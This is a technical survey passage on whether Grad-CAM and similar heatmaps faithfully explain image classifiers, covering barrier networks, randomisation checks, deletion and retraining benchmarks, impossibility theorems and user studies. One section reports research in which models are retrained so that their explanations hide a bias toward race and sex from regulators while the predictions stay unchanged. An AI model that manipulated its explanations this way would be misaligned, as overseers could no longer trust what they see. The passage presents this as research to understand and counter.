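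### A network that cannot use part of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built networks whose output cannot depend on one part of the image. Any highlight in that part is therefore wrong, whatever the network has learned. This avoids the usual difficulty of not knowing which evidence a model used.

They began with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, then a ReLU, a pooling layer and a linear layer that computes the score. They set all the linear weights for the bottom half of the grid to zero, and drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell satisfies

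E[L(i, j)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

The feature maps are h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The bound is above zero wherever that patch is not completely black, including in the bottom half, which has no influence on the score.

In the proof, each channel's weight is an average of random values from the top half, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The weighted sum in any cell therefore follows a bell curve centred on zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average result is positive. The activations determine the curve's width, so brighter patches have a higher bound.

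The theorem proves only that Grad-CAM's formula does not force the useless half to stay dark. Before the ReLU, the expected map is zero everywhere, and a cell in the useless half is positive in only about half of the random draws. The theorem does not cover how training changes the weights, and it applies only to a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

They then trained a realistic network with the same kind of barrier. They removed the last pooling layer of VGG-16, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The top five rows still respond to pixels below them, because every convolution widens the area each cell depends on. They traced the connections back to the image and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24%, cannot affect the output.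 After the network was trained on ImageNet, its top answer was right for 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the barrier.

They made two sets of 100 pictures with an animal in each zone, so that the unseen zone would also contain something for the feature maps to respond to. For one set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another from the same class. For the other, they used an image generator to draw two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other. They then took the square root of the sum of the heatmap's squared values in the unseen zone and expressed it as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole heatmap.

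| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These numbers are not percentages of the highlight. A uniform heatmap would score about 49 on this measure, so Grad-CAM puts most of its highlight where the network could use it. But the correct value is zero, because the animal in the unseen zone had no part in the prediction. The results also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

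Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do little better than Grad-CAM. They don't use gradients, but they also apply a single weight to each channel's whole map. That single weight is therefore enough to cause the fault, however it is calculated.

HiResCAM gets a perfect result here because the barrier makes the gradients zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid, and HiResCAM multiplies by those gradients location by location. Its guarantee doesn't cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. The same zeros also cause an error. When the HiResCAM map is stretched to the size of the photograph, the bottom 61% is blank, though only the bottom 24% of the picture cannot affect the prediction. An animal in the strip between, 37% of the picture, could determine the prediction through the cells above it, but its own location would be blank on every map.

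HiResCAM's guarantee has the same gap, because it applies to cells of the last grid and not to pixels.

### Networks where averaging does no harm

Averaging the gradients causes no error on many widely used networks. Standard ResNets and DenseNets, like GoogLeNet, end in the pooling head that CAM requires, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and CAM all produce the same map. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from their two networks so that the methods would produce different maps.

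The user still has to take the feature maps from the right place. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that a normalisation layer and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling. The ReLU blocks the gradient in some cells but not others, so the methods differ again at the convolutional layer. Someone who asks standard software for a heatmap of "the last convolutional layer" of a ResNet may therefore get a map without the exact relation to the score.

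Cai also gives a theoretical account of the difference. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players by giving each one the average of what it adds over every order in which they could join. If the locations are the players and the payoff is a straight-line approximation of the score, HiResCAM's value for a location is its Shapley value. Grad-CAM's value also equals the Shapley value at the layer directly before the pooling, but not in general.

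There is also an argument for averaging. Cai notes that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while activations reliably keep the layout of the picture, so smoothing the gradients preserves more of that layout. His measurements on 50,000 ImageNet photographs give Grad-CAM some support. On VGG-16, keeping only the highlighted parts of the picture lowered the network's confidence by 22.7% with Grad-CAM and 25.1% with HiResCAM, while removing those parts lowered it by 38.7% and 35.7%, respectively. Grad-CAM did better on both tests, but its maps also had a larger total brightness, which preserves more of the picture in the first test and removes more of it in the second. HiResCAM did slightly better on a combined score that penalises large maps, at 78.4 against 78.1.

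Grad-CAM did worse on vision transformers. Cai tested four sizes of the Swin Transformer, which also pools its last feature maps. When the maps came from a normalisation layer at the start of the last block, Grad-CAM and most related methods did no better on his main measures than heatmaps with random channel weights. He suspects that simple approximations cannot capture the attention layers that follow.

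In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measure how much averaging discards. They arrange the gradients in a table with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every entry in a column with that column's mean. The further this averaged table is from the original, the larger the possible error when the map is used to predict how a small change in the activations will affect the score. In the example with the wheels, the original column is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the averaged one is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the distance between them is √3, or about 1.7.

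They then ask how well a method could do if all channels had to share one spatial pattern, each with its own strength. Grad-CAM fixes that pattern as flat in advance. They prove that the flat pattern is never closer to the real gradients than the best shared pattern, and matches it only when flat is itself a best choice, as it is directly before global average pooling. The proof compares upper limits on the error, so Grad-CAM could still have the smaller error on a particular change.

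Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a method that keeps the strongest few patterns in the gradients and drops the rest, which places it between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. On 859 brain scans with tumours, they divided the share of each heatmap that fell inside the tumour by the share of the image that the tumour covered, so a uniform map would get 1. The median was 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for the new method on the same layer. The new method had the highest median even though it represents the gradients less accurately than HiResCAM, which uses all of them. The strongest pattern held only 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares), and the strongest five held 63–69%. The researchers acknowledge that dropping patterns makes the map more concentrated but less accurate about the model's score.

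In some settings, the choice between the two kinds of heatmap makes little visible difference. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) converts malicious programs into images and classifies them. It compares the two kinds of heatmap on two representative samples, describes the differences as negligible and then uses only Grad-CAM. That may be sound for its networks, but agreement on one model isn't evidence that the heatmaps will agree on a model with a different head.

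### Changing the map and keeping the predictions

Removing the averaging fault does not fix a heatmap to the pixels that matter. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took finished classifiers and trained them further with a second goal, to change their heatmaps. They minimised

total loss = classification loss + λ · map penalty

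The classification loss keeps the predictions accurate, and λ sets the weight of the heatmap penalty. In one version, the penalty is the squared difference between the heatmap and a fixed target that is bright only along the image's border. Training then pushes the highlight to the border of every image, wherever the object is.

Heo and colleagues counted a heatmap as moved if its mean squared difference from the target was at most 0.2. They checked 10,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used in training:

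| Network | Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

In another version of the experiment, the researchers tried to swap the maps of two classes, using images that combined photographs of elephants and fire engines. On ResNet50, this worked for 76.0% of the "elephant" maps and 87.5% of the "fire engine" maps, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. It almost never worked on DenseNet121, so it is not always possible to produce a chosen kind of false map.

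Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed what the network relied on, which would make the new maps correct. They used a DenseNet121 that they had trained to lower the heatmap values in the areas its original maps marked as most important. They then destroyed parts of each picture step by step and measured the score. Destroying parts in the order of importance given by the original maps lowered the scores of the original and altered networks almost identically. Following the new maps lowered the scores less than destroying parts at random. The altered network evidently still relied on much the same areas, although its heatmaps highlighted others. They report this check for one network and one kind of manipulation.

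The ResNet50 result is the most instructive because ResNet50 has a pooling head. Heo and colleagues took its heatmaps from the last block, where Grad-CAM's averaging introduces no error and the cells account for the score exactly. The highlight still moved to the frame. The extra training must have changed the earlier layers so that the evidence reached the cells along the edge of the grid. Those cells can draw on a wide area of the photograph, so the evidence may have come from the object in the middle. A heatmap that is accurate for the final layer can therefore mislead readers about which pixels contributed to the score.

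These experiments prove that a network can predict well even if its heatmap misrepresents its computation. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can have entirely different maps. The experiments do not prove that ordinary training leads to such networks, because ordinary training does not reward moving the highlight. The network with the barrier is closer to the ordinary case, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not train it to produce any particular heatmap, but they had to build the unseen zone by hand. We cannot tell from either experiment how often the map of an unmodified classifier is badly wrong.

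Deliberate manipulation matters most where the developer has a reason to deceive. Heo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's incomes and explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which gave high importance to race and sex. They then trained the model further to hide both from the explanations, with essentially no change in accuracy. They argue that a regulator could not detect the bias without the original model or the training data. That seems too pessimistic if the regulator can run the model. Changing only the entry for race and comparing the two predictions would test for direct reliance on race without a heatmap.

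## How the faithfulness of a heatmap is tested

Without a barrier like the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, nobody knows in advance which regions a classifier uses, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. Some scramble the network to see whether the map changes, or cover highlighted regions to see whether the score falls. Others build tasks in which they know what a model has to use, or prove limits on what users can learn from a class of methods.

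### Scrambling the network

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They had noticed that the heatmaps from several popular methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its edges often lie on the object that a network has recognised.

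The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer back towards the input, so each stage destroyed more of what the network had learned. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. After each change, they redrew the map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

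In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which they could do only by memorising the images. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. A method that draws the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be showing how images relate to their labels.

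Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. Grad-CAM's maps changed when the weights became random and broke up into disconnected pieces when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

Adebayo and colleagues use a very small network to explain how edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Each pixel affects the nine filter positions that cover it, and its gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, the ReLU is active at all nine positions or at none, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes and so does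 the gradient, which makes the edge show up in the map whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

The test result also depends on how one measures the similarity of two maps. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. After several stages of randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the positive and negative signs were scrambled, and when the comparison included them, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

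Whether Grad-CAM passed depends partly on which comparison one trusts. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps by SSIM, an index of how similar two pictures are in local brightness, contrast and structure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals by this index as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM may be a poor measure here, since two smooth maps with large dark areas can score as similar even if their bright spots differ.

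A faithful method must pass the randomization test, but passing is far from enough to show that a method is faithful. Grad-CAM computes its channel weights from gradients that pass back through the upper layers, so randomizing those layers will almost always change the map. A useless method that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and displayed the output would also pass. Grad-CAM passed, yet it highlighted animals in a part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had prevented from affecting the network's output.

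### When similar maps are both right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a faithful method can fail the randomization test. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on an empty background, the strokes are the only content in each picture, so a network with random weights still responds to them and a trained network has to use them too. A faithful method could therefore give similar maps for both networks, and the similarity would come from the pictures. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

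In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose to average the comparison over several tasks that could involve the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the heatmap for image x and network M. Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. A method is insensitive to the network only if this sum is close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used a single natural task for each image.

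Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks that a random network could not get right by chance. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboons. The correct label was always the class from the first group, so the network had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. By this test, guided backpropagation was as sensitive to the network as plain gradients were.

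This shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the network. But for an ordinary single-object classifier, the maps still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so they can't be used to check. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strong enough to separate good methods from bad ones. They did not test Grad-CAM. Their argument does not dispute that it passed, but it makes passing weaker evidence that a method is good.

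The result of the weight test also depends on the network's design. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. Using 15 images, they scored how much the maps changed for guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both forms of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both forms of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

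Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on this detector. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that SSIM scores can be wrong. Randomising Faster R-CNN produced maps with a checkerboard pattern, which made them score as similar even though the pattern's centre had moved. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from this dispute that a check applies to a combination of method, model and task, and that no result proves a method sound or unsound everywhere.

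### Covering parts of the picture

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on rails is to cover the rails and run it again. To check Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of the image after another and recorded how much the class score changed each time, which gives an occlusion map. They then calculated the rank correlation between the occlusion map and the heatmap, which is 1 if both rank the regions in the same order of importance and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

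Over 2,510 PASCAL photographs, the correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. For a model that answers questions about pictures, it was 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. The numbers support that comparison, but 0.261 is a weak correlation, and someone who used Guided Grad-CAM to predict the effect of covering a patch would often be wrong.

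They also compared the question-answering model's heatmaps with records of where people looked to answer the same kind of question. The correlation was only 0.136. The heatmaps agreed much better with how the model's output changed when parts of the picture were hidden, so human attention would have been a bad standard for judging them.

An occlusion map is also an imperfect standard. Its values depend on the size and colour of the patch, and, like Ablation-CAM, it gives too little weight to redundant evidence.

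Later tests remove pixels cumulatively, in the order the heatmap gives. A deletion test starts with the most important pixels and follows the model's confidence as more of them disappear. If the heatmap is right, confidence falls quickly. One common summary is the area over the resulting curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k = 1 to L

Here f is the confidence in the original prediction, x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k steps of deletion, and L is the number of steps. The tester averages the result over many images. Suppose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. The drops from the original confidence are 0.4 and 0.7, and dividing their sum by L + 1 = 3 gives 0.37. A worse ranking might take confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.2, which gives 0.27. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels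 first. With a good map, confidence recovers early.

Wang and colleagues and Cai ran tests of the same kind, keeping or removing a highlighted part of the picture. These tests include the comparison with random channel weights, which Grad-CAM failed on the Swin Transformer.

### Retraining after removal

Greying out thousands of pixels in a photograph may lower a network's confidence because it removes evidence, or because the result is unlike anything in the training set and the network responds erratically. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs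 therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because they were unlike its training data.

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark on this finding, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy means the heatmaps were better at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested five shares between 10% and 90% and trained five networks each time. Their experiments on three sets of photographs required 540 altered datasets.

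One test of retraining used an artificial problem with 16 input features, only four of which carried information. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

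On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random choice of pixels, at every share of pixels removed. Two methods that combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of the image did much better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. This study did not test Grad-CAM.

Two later papers put Grad-CAM near the top of the benchmark, both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM and two versions of the paper's own method clearly beat the rest. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone,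 while removing those chosen by Grad-CAM lowered it much earlier. Grad-CAM also scored slightly better than the method the paper proposed. The researchers suspected that its smooth maps gave it an advantage, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, confirm that the benchmark favours blurry maps. They first removed pixels without consulting any model. On photographs of 200 bird species, they either scattered the removed pixels at random or cut out a single rectangle at a random place. The accuracy of the retrained networks was:

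| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice depends on a network, so neither can faithfully explain one. Yet the rectangle scores far better, because a network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but cannot recover a missing head or wing.

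Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. A filter that sees only the finished map cannot add information about the network. They state this as an inequality:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

A blurred heatmap reveals at most as much about the network as the original, as measured by mutual information, so a test of faithfulness should not consistently score it higher. Yet in the ROAR benchmark, one type of blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. In ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently, the counts were 78 and 76.

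They also prove that a map's score can improve even as the map loses all information about the model. For example, each picture might have two pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability, and a label that is the colour of the left pixel. Half of the heatmaps mark the left pixel and half mark the right, depending on the model. Removing the marked pixel leaves the left pixel in place in half of the cases, so a retrained network can still beat chance. If every heatmap instead marks the left pixel, the maps no longer depend on the model, but their score is perfect because removing the marked pixel always removes all information about the label.

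Blurring brought no consistent gain for Grad-CAM, probably because its maps start from a coarse grid and are already smooth. Grad-CAM's high ranking in the two CIFAR-10 studies is also poor evidence of faithfulness, since any method with similarly coarse, smooth maps would have had an advantage.

ROAR has a more basic limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It measures the accuracy of a newly trained network rather than the one that the heatmaps explain. If a classifier recognises trains only by the tracks, a heatmap that marks the tracks is correct. But when the tracks are removed, the new network learns to recognise the carriages and is just as accurate, so the heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues reply that removing larger shares of the image will eventually remove all the redundant evidence, and that accuracy should then drop sharply. This can reveal that the evidence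 was redundant, but not which part of it the original network used.

### Measures that disagree

If deletion tests and similar tests all measured faithfulness, their results should broadly agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using one CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. They compared four heatmap methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. Grad-CAM was not one of the four, so the results are evidence about the tests but not direct evidence of how Grad-CAM ranks.

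They first removed the most important pixels. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, the best method was multiplying each pixel by its gradient. When they used random colours, the best was SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features using approximate Shapley values. They then removed the least important pixels first, a test in which a good map should keep the confidence high for as long as possible. The order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector, which uses no information about the network, was now among the best.

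Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to how the test removes pixels. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so a map that marks edges looks wrong when the most important pixels are removed first. The same map gives low values to large areas of even colour. Removing those areas has little effect on the network's output, so the map looks right when the least important pixels are removed first.

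Averages over thousands of images also hid large differences between single images. The study ranked the methods for each image and measured the agreement between these rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. The edge detector accounted for part of that agreement because it ranked in much the same place for most images. Without it, the highest value was 0.37. The average ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method is best for a particular image.

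Tomsett and colleagues also tried a measure that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in the output with the pixel's value on the heatmap. Its correlation with the deletion score ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients. The two measures have similar names in the literature but evidently measure different things. The researchers stress that one small network cannot show how common the problem is, and they recommend using several measures and looking for the reasons when they conflict.

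A deletion curve records how the network responded to altered pictures, so if removing the region a heatmap highlights has no effect, the heatmap is suspect. But small differences in average score between two methods, such as the one between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in Cai's measurements on VGG-16, may come from the colour used to fill the deleted region or the size of the highlighted region.

### Tasks with a known answer

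Many papers compare the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object instead of using masking. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the highlight and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. The pointing game is a simpler test of whether the brightest point of the map lies on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues extended it by letting a method reject a class if its map was too faint, and they counted the rejection as a success if the object was absent. In this version, Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases and a rival method, c-MWP, in 60.30%.

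Draelos and Carin reject overlap between the heatmap and the object as a test of faithfulness, because a correct map has low overlap whenever the model relied on something other than the object. Asking people how well a highlight fits the object has the same flaw, since they are estimating the overlap by eye.

Once a map is known to be faithful for other reasons, its overlap with the object can be used to describe the model. HiResCAM is exact at the last grid for networks with a single fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin found low overlap for HiResCAM on their networks of this kind, and they infer that the networks partly relied on the background and on other objects. That inference needs some care, because overlap is also low when a network uses only a small part of the object, which they say classifiers often do.

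They also claim that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of model. They are right that a proof is better than any benchmark for the cells of the last grid, but no such proof exists for the pixels of the photograph, where experiments are still the only evidence.

Synthetic tasks avoid this problem because the designer decides what determines the answer. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs are one example. A larger one is CLEVR-XAI, a 2020 benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. The program that draws each scene records where every object is and which objects the question concerns. If the question asks for the colour of the only cylinder, the tester can calculate how much of the heatmap falls on the cylinder. Unlike an object outline in a photograph, this region comes from the logic of the question,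 and the designer can remove background cues, such as the tracks that reveal a train.

Even here, the known answer describes what a model needs, which may not be what it used. The network for the pairs of photographs was right only about 77% of the time, so in many cases it must have used something other than the intended photograph, or misread it. The standard is most reliable for images that a very accurate model gets right. For questions that take several steps, the designer must also decide what a correct map should highlight. To find the colour of the cube to the left of the sphere, for example, a model has to locate the sphere first, so the map could be expected to highlight the sphere, the cube or both.

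Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoid this uncertainty with their barrier, but their test can detect only highlights in the unseen zone. All tests of this kind are also subject to Chaszczewicz's warning that a method can do well on specially built data and still do poorly on the data a user cares about.

### What theory rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can learn from an explanation how a model would respond to a change in its input. A user might want to know, for example, whether the model's output depends on a watermark on an X-ray. The paper's theorem covers methods that give each input feature a number and satisfy two conditions.

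A method is complete if the numbers for all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the number assigned to feature j, f(x) is the output for the given input, and E[f(X)] is the average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

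Three models with a single feature show why this is a problem. All three output 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the input, where the feature is 1. Between these points, the first model's output rises steadily, the second's reaches 1 halfway and stays there, and the third's climbs to 1.5 halfway and then falls back to 1. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature the same attribution, 1 − 0 = 1, in all three models. That number can't distinguish the models, even though a small increase in the feature at the input will raise the first model's output, may leave the second's unchanged and may lower the third's.

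Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. They treat the user's decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for instance that the output does not respond to the feature and that it does. Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis in any model where it holds, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of accepting the second in any model where that one holds. For every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its output,

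specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would do equally well.

The theorem has two requirements. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black image normally does. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks with ReLUs meet this condition, but purely linear models do not, and most methods give the right answer for them.

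The result also concerns the worst case: it proves that heatmap values alone cannot justify confidence, but they might still usually be right for networks produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and using heatmap values to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but all five methods were close to chance on images, where each pixel counted as a feature. Testing single pixels is a harsh standard, since people read heatmaps by region.

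The impossibility theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM has no baseline, it assigns values to the cells of a late layer, and its values do not generally add up to a difference in output. On a network with a pooling head, the values before the ReLU do add up to the score minus the bias. But the score there is a linear function of the cells, and the theorem excludes such models, so it does not contradict the exact result for CAM.

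The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, but a similar argument shows that Grad-CAM can be unreliable. In the earlier example with wheels in two corners, the network's fully connected layer had a weight of 2 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a second network has the weight of 2 in the bottom right instead. Both networks have the same score and the same average gradient, so Grad-CAM draws the same map for both. But removing the wheels in the bottom right lowers the second network's score to 0 without changing the first's.

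Suppose a user who sees this map says with probability p that the bottom right matters. Both networks produce the same map, so p is the same for both. The user is right about the first network with probability 1 − p and about the second with probability p. Specificity and sensitivity therefore add up to at most 1, which is again the inequality of Bilodeau and colleagues. This simple version applies to any set of networks that includes these two. A user who knows that the network has a pooling head can rule both out.

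Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. In the example, the gradient in the bottom right is 0 for the first network and 2 for the second. Grad-CAM computes both values, but its averaging step removes the difference between them. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times on altered inputs. They think this can work better than complicated explanation methods, although it brings back the problem of choosing realistic alterations.

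For explanations meant to hold across several models, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. A stable ranking stays the same across equally good models, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which holds when equally good models disagree about which features matter more. The proof assistant Lean has checked its four-line core.

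Trains and tracks are features of this kind. One classifier may rely mostly on the trains and another, equally accurate, mostly on the tracks. A faithful ranking has to put trains first for one classifier and tracks first for the other, so it cannot be stable. The theorem still allows a faithful heatmap of a single network. But if a user retrains the classifier and gets a different map, the difference alone is not a reason to call either map wrong. A map from one network also cannot establish what other networks trained on the same photographs rely on.

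## Whether heatmaps help people notice a model's mistakes

People who see a heatmap beside a prediction usually want to know whether to believe the prediction. Tests of faithfulness don't answer that, because they don't involve people looking at the map. Selvaraju and colleagues included studies with people in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, and later studies have shown heatmaps to crowd workers, machine learning practitioners and doctors.

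### The original user studies

In their first study, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained objects from exactly two labelled classes and made a separate visualisation for each class. They asked 43 crowd workers which of the two classes each visualisation depicted. Across 90 image-class pairs, the workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM therefore did modestly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Workers could identify the class a map depicted whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

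In the second study, which was about trust, Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with AlexNet. VGG-16 is more accurate on PASCAL photographs, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. They showed 54 workers a visualisation from each network for the same photograph and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average score in favour of VGG-16 was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps help people trust the better model.

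The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that the predictions could not reveal the answer. As a result, no worker saw a mistake. Guided backpropagation produced most of the effect, even though its pictures hardly change when a network's weights are random. The workers may have been responding partly to how clean the pictures looked.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Guided Grad-CAM to examine images that VGG-16 had misclassified. They write that with the maps "these mistakes seem justifiable", and count this as a benefit. It helps a developer who already knows that the answer is wrong and wants to see what led to the error. But a map that makes a mistake look reasonable could harm a user who doesn't know the answer is wrong.

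### Doctors and nurses

The best-known success in the original paper involves a classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 on the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on other pictures from the same search engine, but was only 82% accurate on a separate test set balanced by gender.

Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network made these mistakes because 78% of the doctors in its training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network was right 90% of the time.

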